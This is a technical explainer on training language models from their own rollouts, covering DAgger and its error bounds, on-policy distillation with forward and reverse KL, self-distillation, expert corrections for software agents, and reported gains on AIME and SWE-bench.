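2. In round $i$, a mixture policy $\pi_i = \beta_i \pi_T + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$ generates new attempts. At each step the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$, and the student acts otherwise.
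3. The teacher states what it would do in every state that came up, including those where the student acted. These answers become the labels, even though the attempt may have continued with the student's action.
4. The developer adds the labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. The developer trains a new student on the whole collection and returns to step 2. After the last round, the developer keeps whichever student performs best in validation.

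In the puzzle of making 24 from 8, 3, 2 and 1, suppose the student opens with 8 + 3. The teacher labels the opening board with 8 × 3, the move in the gold trace, and labels the board {11, 2, 1} with 11 + 1. The next student trains on both labels, so it practices choosing 8 × 3 at the start and also reaching 24 after 8 + 3. A fixed solution gives it only the first kind of practice.

Mixing in the teacher's actions is optional, but it saves labels because early students make many mistakes and reach states that a better student would never see. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ shrink to zero as the rounds continue. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule often works best, with the teacher acting alone in the first round and the student acting alone in all later rounds. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) mixes the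 two policies turn by turn for language-model agents that use software tools.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person supplied the correct steering for each image, and the student was a linear controller that steered from images of 25 by 19 pixels. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. Training on more of the person's laps did not improve the student, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round. With it, the student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

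In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program. Students trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. Students trained with DAgger also got stuck, but the planner labeled those positions with the action it would take, and the students learned to get out.

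Both experiments fit the explanation that students fail in unfamiliar states, but neither rules out other causes. The students were linear models, and the planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, which its student could not. A linear model has so little capacity that it keeps making errors however many demonstrations it sees, which also helps explain why more data did not improve the results. Spencer and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train neural networks on seven standard control tasks, with 25 demonstrations for each, and the networks performed within the teacher's margin of error on nearly every task.

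### Why one of the rounds must produce a good student

Each round of DAgger changes the student, which changes the states it visits and the data collected there. This process does not obviously converge. Ross and colleagues treated the rounds as a repeated game from online learning theory and proved that DAgger produces a good student.

In each round of the game, a learner commits to a policy and then finds out how that policy will be scored. In DAgger, the score in round $i$ is the imitation loss over the states that came up in that round:

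$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s;\pi)\big].$$

The learner's *regret* is the difference between its average loss over $N$ rounds and the average loss of the best single policy, chosen afterwards with all the data in view. A *no-regret* method is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. For a method with average regret $\gamma_N$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N} \;+\; \gamma_N.$$

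Once the teacher stops taking turns, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the loss of student $i$ on the states that student $i$ reached. Behaviour cloning does not control this loss. The left side is the average of this loss over all the students, and at least one student's loss must be no higher than the average. So some round produces a student whose loss on its own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$.

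When a student does badly in the states it reaches, DAgger adds those states, with the right answers, to the training data. To keep doing badly, each new student would have to fail in new ways that the accumulated data did not prevent. Retraining on all the data so far is no-regret for certain well-behaved losses, so on average the students end up doing about as well as the best single fixed policy could do on all the collected data.

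Combining this with the recoverability bound gives DAgger's guarantee. After a number of rounds of order $\mu H$, ignoring logarithmic factors, some student satisfies

$$J(\pi_T) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mu H\varepsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a term that does not grow with the horizon. This version of the theorem allows unlimited attempts in each round. With only a few attempts per round, the proof needs a number of rounds of order $\mu^2H^2$, although about 15 were enough in the racing game.

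The guarantee depends on $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best available student on all the collected states. If no setting of the student's weights can copy the teacher on those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large no matter how many rounds are run. The theorem applies to the best student of the series, which may not be the last. It also requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape as a function of its weights, so the theorem does not strictly cover language models.

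The argument does not require keeping all the old data. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that any no-regret method works, including gradient descent on each newly collected batch. On-policy distillation resembles this variant, since it usually updates the student on fresh rollouts and then discards them.

### With one reward at the end, the offline bound is already linear

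The classical setting gives a reward at every step, such as for each second a car stays on the road, so one early mistake can lose up to $H$ units of reward. In a mathematics problem with an answer checker, the total reward is at most one unit, given at the end, which removes a factor of $H$ from the offline bound.

The argument is the same as before. The student can do worse than the teacher only if it makes at least one mistake, which happens with probability at most $H\varepsilon$. Since no attempt can lose more than 1,

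$$J(\pi_T) - J(\pi_\theta) \;\le\; H\varepsilon.$$

With an error rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the student's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the teacher's. If the total reward is at most $R$, the offline bound is $RH\varepsilon$, and DAgger's is $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus the term that does not grow with $H$. The quadratic bound is the case $R = H$.

For problems with a single right-or-wrong reward, then, both bounds are linear in the classical theory, so DAgger does not improve the bound from quadratic to linear. If the error rates are similar, DAgger's bound is smaller by at most a factor of $1/\mu$. For example, if a teacher that took over after any single mistake lost at most 5 percentage points of its success rate, $\mu$ would be 0.05 and DAgger's bound would be 20 times smaller. If some mistakes cannot be repaired, $\mu$ is 1 and DAgger has no advantage.

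Linear growth can still be severe. At the same error rate, the offline bound for an attempt of 12,000 tokens is 1.2, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. But the classical argument for quadratic compounding does not apply to this kind of task.

### At a dead end, the teacher has nothing useful to show

A strict dead end is the case where $\mu$ equals the whole reward. In the puzzle, the step 8 − 3 = 5 loses the whole reward even if the teacher takes over immediately, so DAgger's bound has the same order as the offline one. The student has to learn to avoid the board {5, 2, 1}, because no sequence of steps from there solves the puzzle.

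Spencer and colleagues compare three small problems that differ only in how hard it is to recover. In each, the student receives no penalty in one good state and a penalty of 1 per step in every other state. The teacher never leaves the good state, so its demonstrations include no examples of returning to it.

| How fast the teacher can return to the good state | Behaviour cloning | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
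| In one step | up to order $H^2\varepsilon$ | order $H\varepsilon$ |
| In $k$ steps | up to order $H^2\varepsilon$ | order $kH\varepsilon$ |
| Never | up to order $H^2\varepsilon$ | up to order $H^2\varepsilon$ |

Behaviour cloning can fail even when the student could return to the teacher's path in a single step, because the student has never seen that step. DAgger helps most when the teacher can recover easily but the student doesn't know how. In language models, this corresponds to a practical dead end that a teacher could escape.

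Interaction can also help a student avoid a strict dead end when the fatal choice comes on a board that the gold trace doesn't cover. The gold trace already covers the opening board, where the student chooses between 8 × 3 and 8 − 3. But a student that opens with 8 + 3 can make another fatal choice on {11, 2, 1}, where 11 × 2 = 22 leaves no way to reach 24. DAgger supplies a label for that board, which the gold trace lacks.

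Because $\mu$ is a maximum, it equals the whole reward if the student can reach even one dead end, even if the student almost never goes there and all its other mistakes are harmless. The exact formula for the student's loss is more informative because it weights each mistake by the reward lost. If one mistake in a hundred loses the whole reward and the rest are harmless, the loss is $0.01\,H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$, although $\mu$ is still 1.

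For written reasoning, $\mu$ also depends on whether the teacher can detect an error and has enough tokens left to start again. Von Recum and colleagues found that QwQ-32B usually still reached the right answer when it took over a much smaller model's disturbed reasoning, so a strong teacher can recover from most such mistakes. But this finding describes the typical outcome on problems that the models could already solve, whereas $\mu$ is the worst case.

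DAgger also can't distinguish a fatal mistake from a harmless one, because its loss counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car on a road beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the teacher steers straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. A student that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the teacher at almost every step, and DAgger might learn to do this.

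Their alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the student act up to a random step, tries some action there and has the teacher finish the attempt. It then trains the student to choose actions after which the teacher's total loss over the remaining steps is low. In the puzzle, the teacher would succeed after 8 + 3 and fail after 8 − 3, so AggreVaTe would penalise only 8 − 3.

This can go wrong when the teacher is much better than the student. Suppose a skilled driver takes a narrow road between two cliffs because it is shorter than the safe route. AggreVaTe scores the narrow road by how well the *teacher* would do on it, so it may send the student down a road the student cannot drive.

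### What the lower bound covers

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper also gives an example in which the quadratic loss occurs, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions. The example proves that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's states can lose an amount of order $H^2\varepsilon$. It does not prove that learning from fixed demonstrations must lead to quadratic compounding, because a reasonable method might not produce such a policy from a given amount of data.

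Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning matches the teacher exactly on this example after a single demonstration. The quadratic loss appears only if one assumes that the student still makes mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$. The example therefore applies to analyses of supervised learning that start from a count of disagreements with the teacher, and does not limit every method that uses fixed data.

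Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds for every learner, in tasks with a finite number of states $|\mathcal{S}|$ and a reward at each step. After $N$ demonstrations, any method loses an amount of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$ on some task, because it has to guess in states it has never seen. The bound still holds if the learner can query the teacher during $N$ attempts of its own, and behaviour cloning already achieves the same order when the teacher is deterministic, so interaction brings no improvement in the worst case. Interaction can help when mistakes are recoverable. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), Rajaraman and colleagues showed in 2021 that DAgger's loss is at most of order $\mu|\mathcal{S}|H/N$, which is smaller than the general bound when $\mu$ is smaller than $H$.

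A learner with fixed demonstrations can also beat the quadratic rate if it knows how actions change the state. For deterministic teachers, Rajaraman and colleagues gave such a method, which never queries the teacher and falls short of its performance by at most an amount of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^{3/2}/N$. A language model's developer always knows how actions change the state, because the next state is the old text plus one token. There are far too many possible texts for any of these formulas to give a useful figure for a language model, but training on fixed data need not cause quadratic growth.

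Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of the classical work. They say it proves lower bounds for particular algorithms but no general separation between offline and online imitation. The guarantees also depend on the loss. The classical analysis counts disagreements with the teacher, while SFT minimises the negative log-probability of the teacher's tokens. Foster and colleagues have shown that offline training with the SFT loss can match DAgger's guarantees if the student can represent its teacher.

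## How is a language model trained on its own rollouts?

In DAgger, the teacher gives the right action in every state the student reaches. A language model teacher can also give feedback that takes less compute, because it assigns a probability to any text, including text it did not write. On-policy distillation usually uses these probabilities. The student generates an attempt, and the teacher scores each token without generating anything.

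### One training step

The version that Thinking Machines describe has four stages.

1. The student samples rollouts for a batch of prompts, and the program records the log-probability that the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads each rollout once and returns the log-probability that it would have given to each of those tokens after the same preceding text.
3. The program subtracts one from the other at every position:

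$$A_t = \log p_T - \log p_\theta,$$

where $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the chosen token $y_t$ in state $s_t$.

4. The program updates the student's weights, raising the probability of tokens with a positive $A_t$ and lowering the probability of those with a negative one. The updated student then generates new rollouts.

Scoring a rollout takes little compute because the teacher processes every position in a single pass. Generating text takes one pass per token, but the smaller student does all of it. The teacher can also score a partial rollout, so the student doesn't have to reach an answer.

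Reinforcement-learning software already samples rollouts and weights each token by a number called its advantage. On-policy distillation uses $A_t$ as the advantage. Much of this software also penalises the student for diverging from a reference model, and Thinking Machines note that replacing the reference model with the teacher can take one line of code.

This update lowers the reverse KL at each state the student visits. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiating the reverse KL produces one term from the change in the student's probabilities and another from the change in their logarithms. The latter sums to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1. What remains is

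$$\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big].$$

One sampled token therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the gradient at that state.

### Three tokens with numbers

Suppose the student writes "6 × 14 = 74, 74 − 20 = 54" in the ticket problem, and each number is one token. The table shows three of the tokens, with invented probabilities. A *logit* is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The last column shows how far the update pushes the chosen token's logit, before scaling by the learning rate.

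| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | $A_t$ | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "×" after "6" | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 | +0.16 |
| "74" after "6 × 14 =" | 0.30 | 0.001 | −5.70 | −3.99 |
| "54" after "74 − 20 =" | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 | +0.005 |

The push on a token equals $A_t$ times one minus the student's probability for that token, so the probability of a token that the student was nearly certain to write barely changes. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same two factors. Almost all the correction here falls on the faulty multiplication. The wrong final answer even receives a tiny reward, because 54 follows from 74.

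Lowering the logit of "74" also raises the logits of the alternatives. Suppose the student gives "84" a probability of 0.65 and "94" a probability of 0.05, while the teacher gives them 0.998 and 0.001. The update raises the logit of "84" by 3.71 and that of "94" by 0.29, in proportion to the probability the student already gave each. The logit of "94" rises even though 94 is wrong, because the teacher's score for "74" doesn't indicate which replacement is right. Averaged over everything the student might have sampled in this state, the changes are +1.34 for "84", −1.22 for "74" and −0.11 for "94", so with enough rollouts the logit of "94" falls too.

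### From scheduled sampling to on-policy distillation

Early attempts to train on a model's own text had no teacher to label it. Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, replaces some reference tokens in the model's input with the model's own predictions but keeps the reference text as the target. This exposes the model to unfamiliar states, but the targets don't depend on what it wrote. If it wrote "6 × 14 = 74" instead of "6 × 14 = 84", the next target would still be "84 − 20 = 64".

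A teacher model labels text that the student generates. ImitKD did this in 2020, and Agarwal and colleagues describe ImitKD as minimising forward KL on an even mixture of fixed and student-generated text. In 2023 they made the mixture adjustable and called the method Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). MiniLLM, also from 2023, minimises the reverse KL of whole responses. The Thinking Machines version is simpler than both because it scores one token per position and does not account for later tokens. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), scoring only the sampled token has become the most common choice.

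### One token or the whole distribution

If the teacher's full next-token distribution is available, the program can calculate the average pushes in the example directly and avoid the false boost to "94". This takes more memory, because the program has to store a number for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, found that comparing full distributions gave somewhat better results than using only the sampled token. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) notes that the single-token signal can also reduce the variety of a student's answers.

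Many developers compromise by comparing only the $k$ most probable tokens, and it matters whether these are the student's or the teacher's. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the student's top 16, so no update directly raises the probability of a token that the teacher ranks highly but the student ranks below 16th. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the teacher's top tokens, which keeps such tokens in the comparison. Both leave out the probability of tokens outside the list. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines that probability into a single entry, so the student still learns whether it puts too much probability outside the list, but not on which tokens.

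None of these methods removes the other source of noise, which is that the student visits only a few of the states it could reach.

### Why reverse KL mostly strengthens what the student already does

Consider the state just after "6 × 14 = 74". Suppose the teacher would write "Wait" with probability 0.6 and "so" with probability 0.4, while the student writes "Wait" once in 100,000 times and "so" otherwise. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives how strongly each divergence pushes the logit of a token $v$ when the program uses the full distributions:

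$$\text{forward: } \pi_T(v) - \pi_\theta(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } \pi_\theta(v)\Big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) - \log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}\Big].$$

Forward KL pushes "Wait" up by 0.6. Reverse KL multiplies the bracketed term by the student's probability, so its push is only about 0.00012, or 5,000 times weaker. The bracketed term grows as the student's probability falls, but only logarithmically, which is far too slow to offset the smaller multiplier.

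When the update uses only sampled tokens, it can reward "Wait" only when the student writes it, which is rare. When the student writes "so" instead, the update lowers the probability of "so" and divides the freed probability among the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, which gives "Wait" very little. A student that almost never retracts a step will therefore be slow to learn the habit this way. Reverse KL could still build up any habit in principle, because a language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, and practice in other states may help through the shared weights.

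Forward KL is hard to estimate from the student's rollouts because each token must be weighted by the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, which is 60,000 for "Wait". *D²-OPD* (2026) uses forward KL so that rare tokens still get a training signal, and avoids these weights by summing exactly over the teacher's top tokens.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that with reverse KL, a small step towards a better teacher can make the student worse. Suppose a problem has an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The student gives them probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%, and the teacher 50%, 1% and 49%, so the teacher's average reward is 0.505 against the student's 0.35. Reverse KL mainly penalises the student's mediocre answers, because the teacher rarely gives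 them. An idealised update (a natural-gradient step, which measures its size by the change in the model's probabilities) moves probability from the mediocre answer to the other two. The bad answer gains four times as much as the excellent one, mainly because the student already gave it seven times as much probability, so the average reward falls.

The same idealised step on forward KL moves every probability straight towards the teacher's, so the reward rises. The proof assumes that the student can represent that direction and that the states it visits stay fixed. If the student can match its teacher, reverse KL also eventually reaches the teacher in this example, so the loss of reward is temporary. It matters when training stops early or the student can't fully match the teacher.

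### Scoring the next token or looking ahead

The update so far judges each token by the teacher's probability for that token alone. The exact gradient for whole responses also gives a token credit or blame for everything that follows:

$$R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} A_{t'}.$$

Suppose the teacher and student agree on all the other tokens in the ticket rollout. Then the correct "×" has a total of 0.41 − 5.70 + 0.05 = −5.24, and the update discourages it because of a later multiplication error. This would average out over many rollouts, since "×" is usually followed by 84, but the noise grows with the length of the text. Thinking Machines score only the next token for simplicity, and they found no gain from including later tokens.

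Gu and colleagues do look ahead in MiniLLM. Each later token adds a penalty on average, because the expected value of $A_t$ is minus the reverse KL and so is never positive. A student can lower its total penalty by stopping early, and theirs began to give empty responses. They correct this by dividing the sum by the number of remaining tokens. To reduce noise, they also compute the next-token part exactly over the vocabulary and use sampling only for the later part.

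A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 weights the score $k$ tokens later by $\gamma^k$, so later scores count, but less than immediate ones. Song and Zheng tested one such method, γOPD, and report that full look-ahead ($\gamma = 1$) produced much larger gradients and quickly narrowed the student's range of outputs, while an intermediate $\gamma$ worked better.

Scoring each token without considering its effect on later ones can also reduce the student's reward. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which student and teacher differ only on one branch after the first choice. Next-token scoring gives the first choice no gradient, and the student settles at an expected reward of 1/3, compared with 2/5 under the full gradient. The example uses a deliberately restricted student, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

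Looking ahead doesn't fully solve the problem of dead ends, either. If the student opens the number puzzle with 8 − 3 = 5, the puzzle can't be solved from the resulting board, {5, 2, 1}. The later scores measure whether the teacher would have made the same moves from that board, so the student can match the teacher perfectly there and still fail. Penalising the opening for its result requires adding a reward for the final answer to the look-ahead sum, as *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs* (Li, Li and Liu, 2025) does.

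### Choosing the starting point and the states

Developers rarely begin on-policy distillation with an untrained student. Agarwal and colleagues assume the student already writes text good enough for the teacher to give useful feedback on, and Gu and colleagues first fine-tune theirs on reference answers. Thinking Machines start with a student trained on teacher-written solutions to 400,000 prompts. They do this because SFT uses forward KL and can introduce new tokens, such as "Wait", which reverse KL then selects among. SFT can introduce only habits that appear in the fixed solutions, so if none contains a retraction, the student may still lack that move when distillation begins.

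Teacher text can also enter during training. Before each update, GKD randomly chooses between the student's text and the fixed dataset. MiniLLM mixes within a response, sampling each token from a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. Gu and colleagues added the blend because small students sometimes produced repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. Blending changes how often each partial response appears in training, so they reweight each token by the ratio of the student's probability to the blend's. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for all the preceding tokens, but that product varies too much, so they use only the current token's ratio as an approximation.

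Another option is to collect more states from each attempt. A rollout follows only one continuation from each position, even if the teacher scores every possible next token. In *Branching On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for positions where the student is uncertain or disagrees with its teacher, choose up to three, and have the student write two new continuations from each. The teacher scores these branches too, and the loss counts each shared beginning only once.

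### Teachers that write the next action

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probability for text that another model wrote, and most companies that sell access to their models don't provide it. A developer who can get only the teacher's text can use DAgger instead and have the teacher write what it would do.

This suits *agents*, which are language models that work in turns, each time writing some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file, and then reading the output. The state is the whole history, including those outputs. Li and colleagues train software agents by having the teacher write an action at every turn of each attempt. As in the original algorithm, the program carries out the teacher's action at a shrinking share of the turns, but the student trains on all of the teacher's actions. Li and colleagues use the ordinary SFT loss for this training.

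Early in training, the teacher's turns keep a weak student's attempts from failing before they reach anything worth learning from. The program mixes whole turns rather than individual tokens, so each command comes from a single model.

Li and colleagues also test a scheme in which the student takes the first several turns and the teacher finishes the attempt. The student's share grows over time. They call the scheme AggreVaTe-style, but it shares only AggreVaTe's way of collecting attempts. AggreVaTe trains the student on how bad each action is, whereas here the student still copies the teacher's actions.

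*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents *on-policy expert corrections*, a method that also has the teacher finish a rollout the student began.

1. The student starts to fix a software bug, and the program draws a random turn between 0 and 30 for the handover.
2. At that turn the teacher takes over. The program reformats the history to suit the teacher but doesn't reveal that another model wrote it.
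3. The teacher works until the attempt ends, and the program runs the project's tests. It discards attempts that fail.
4. The program also discards attempts with signs of a loop, such as the same action three times in a row or 20 consecutive file reads.
5. The student trains on the teacher's turns only. Its own turns stay in the context but do not count in the loss.

In one example, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The teacher then took over, found the bug, and wrote a patch that passed.

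Because the teacher finishes the attempt, its advice can be checked. In ordinary DAgger, the teacher suggests one action that the program may never carry out, so no test can show whether it would have worked. A single handover also takes less computation. Lauffer explains in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that consulting the teacher at every turn means reprocessing the history each time, while a single handover requires this only once. But the method loses DAgger's no-regret guarantee, because the teacher's actions determine the states after the handover.

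Discarding failures also means that the data contain only student states from which the teacher recovered. A student can learn from them how to escape a practical dead end, but the data include no attempts that reached a strict dead end, and the loss never covers the student's turns that led there.

| Method | Who acts during collection | What the student trains on | What the teacher must supply |
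|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Its own tokens, weighted by $A_t$ | Probabilities |
| DAgger-style | Student or teacher, drawn at each turn | The teacher's action at every turn | Text |
| AggreVaTe-style | Student, then teacher | The teacher's action at every turn | Text |
| On-policy expert corrections | Student, then teacher | The teacher's turns in successful attempts | Text |

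The last three need only the teacher's text because they use forward KL. The gradient of forward KL is an average over the teacher's possible outputs, so it can be estimated from tokens the teacher generated. Reverse KL averages over the student's outputs instead and requires the teacher's probability for each token.

Having the teacher write whole actions weakens the link to the student's states. The teacher's turn starts from the student's history, but from the second token onwards the teacher is continuing its own text. This makes little difference for an agent that takes dozens of short turns. But when the model answers a mathematics problem in one turn, the only state at the start of a turn is the question itself, so turn-by-turn DAgger becomes SFT on the teacher's solutions. To correct the student halfway through such a solution, the developer has to split the solution into steps.

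### One model as both student and teacher

A developer who has correct solutions but no stronger model can use *on-policy self-distillation*, in which one model is both student and teacher. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the student's prompt contains only the question. The teacher's prompt also contains the reference solution and an instruction to understand it and then solve the problem in its own way. The teacher writes no answer and only computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's rollout.

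In the ticket problem, the teacher's prompt includes the gold trace, which contains 6 × 14 = 84. When the student's text reaches "6 × 14 =", the teacher therefore puts more probability on 84 than the same model would without the trace. The student is trained to match those probabilities given only the question. SFT would train the student to copy the gold trace, whereas here the teacher uses the trace to score the student's own attempt. The student's text therefore determines the states it is trained on.

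Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher's weights fixed at their starting values, which made training more stable. They compare full distributions, and forward KL worked better than reverse KL in their tests. The teacher and student differed most on connecting words typical of a reasoning style, and these differences outweighed those on mathematical tokens. The researchers therefore cap how much any one vocabulary entry can add to the loss at a position. Generating 4,096 tokens per attempt was not consistently better than generating 1,024. Later tokens are easier to predict from what came before, so the teacher has less to correct.

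Song and Zheng describe related methods that replace the solution given to the teacher with a demonstration (SDFT) or with feedback on the student's attempt (SDPO), such as an error message from a program the student wrote.

### Distributional DAgger

Agrawal and colleagues combine this kind of teacher with forward KL and look-ahead in a method called DistIL. It is a distributional version of DAgger, in which the teacher supplies a distribution over actions for each state instead of a single action. If the teacher's probabilities are hidden, it supplies samples from the distribution. The feedback given to the teacher is a successful attempt by the same student for science questions, the log of failed tests for programming, and the reference solution for very hard mathematics problems.

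With $\ell(s;\theta)$ as the imitation loss at a state, the gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s_t;\theta)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\sum_{t'>t}\ell(s_{t'};\theta)\Big].$$

The left sum is ordinary imitation at the states the student visited. The right sum, which GKD leaves out, lowers the probability of tokens that led to high losses later. In practice, Agrawal and colleagues average the later losses so that long answers don't get a larger penalty just for being long.

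At a fixed state, $\ell$ differs from forward KL only by the teacher's entropy, which the student can't affect. When the update also accounts for how the student's tokens lead to later states, it steers the student away from text after which the teacher's entropy is high, even if the two models agree there. This may help the student avoid confused reasoning, but it can also discourage a sound approach that allows many continuations.

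The method's guarantee resembles DAgger's. The bound on the student's shortfall includes the recoverability constant times the horizon. The bound shrinks as training continues, and it shrinks faster when the teacher's choices are nearly deterministic. The guarantee requires the student's attempts to overlap sufficiently with the teacher's. It also assumes that the feedback makes the teacher at least as good as the student on average, which would not hold for a model that misreads an error log.

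## How much does training on own rollouts gain over fixed traces?

Published gains from training on a student's own rollouts range from nothing to more than 20 percentage points. Most of the large gains are in mathematics, where developers usually start with a student already trained on fixed solutions.

### Competition mathematics

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter student after offline distillation. The table gives the student's accuracy, as reproduced by Thinking Machines, on AIME'24, the 2024 math competition exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

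| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours for the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On AIME'24, on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning by 6.8 points with a tenth of the compute. Both methods train the student on its own rollouts, so this advantage comes from the teacher's feedback rather than from training on its own rollouts. The 19.4-point gain over offline distillation is harder to interpret because the on-policy student had an extra training stage of 1,800 GPU-hours, and the table has no result for a student that spent those extra hours on fixed traces.

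The offline student already solved 90.0% of the AIME'24 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and on-policy distillation raised this to 93.3%. The Qwen team take the increase as a sign that the student explores a wider range of solutions. But the exam has only 30 problems, so the increase is one problem. Most of the gain came from the student more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

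Thinking Machines ran a similar experiment on the untuned base version of the same model. Fine-tuning on solutions to 400,000 prompts brought its AIME'24 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using roughly 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each, then raised the score to 70%.

They estimate that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. They did not train that model but extrapolated from a trend in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They call the estimate optimistic for SFT because the trend might stall. Training the student on the further 1.6 million prompts would take $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, while on-policy distillation took about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$, including the teacher's scoring. On-policy distillation therefore uses about nine times less compute if the solutions already exist, and about thirty times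 less if a teacher model must generate them.

The teacher also changed between the two stages. QwQ-32B wrote the fixed solutions, and Qwen3-8B, a finished model built on the same base as the student, scored the rollouts. Thinking Machines chose Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B. Some of the saving may therefore come from a better-suited teacher.

Training on fixed traces can take a model above 70% or 74%. Thinking Machines point out that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size that learned from DeepSeek's solutions by offline distillation, scores 86% on AIME'24. Its developers did not say how many prompts they used. The mathematics results are good evidence that on-policy distillation takes little compute to improve a student that has finished SFT, but much weaker evidence that fixed traces could not have improved it as much.

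### Software agents

If errors compound, agents should gain more from training on their own rollouts, because an early mistake can affect dozens of later steps. The standard test is SWE-bench Verified, in which agents try to fix real bugs and each project's own tests check the result. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 2,338 other software tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter coding model as the teacher. They tested the students on 466 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

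| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT on the teacher's attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained students. DAgger-style training beat SFT by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, and beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points. On-policy distillation beat SFT by only 0.5 points for the smaller student, or about two problems.

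The standard error of the difference between two scores would be nearly 3 points if they came from independent samples of 466 problems. All the students were tested on the same problems, so the true standard error is probably smaller, though it doesn't include variation between training runs. SFT, on-policy distillation and DAgger also ranked in the same order on 100 held-out training tasks for both students. The evidence that DAgger beats SFT is therefore fairly good, but its lead over on-policy distillation is less certain.

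The comparison between DAgger and SFT is also one of the cleaner ones, because both train the student to reproduce the same teacher's written actions with the same loss. The main difference is who wrote the history before each action. They also differ in that the SFT data included only attempts that passed the tests, while DAgger-style training used the teacher's action at every turn.

On-policy distillation and DAgger use different losses. In DAgger, the teacher also takes some of the turns, which keeps a weak student's early attempts on course. After 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 13% of a 100-problem subset of the benchmark with on-policy distillation and 20% with DAgger-style training.

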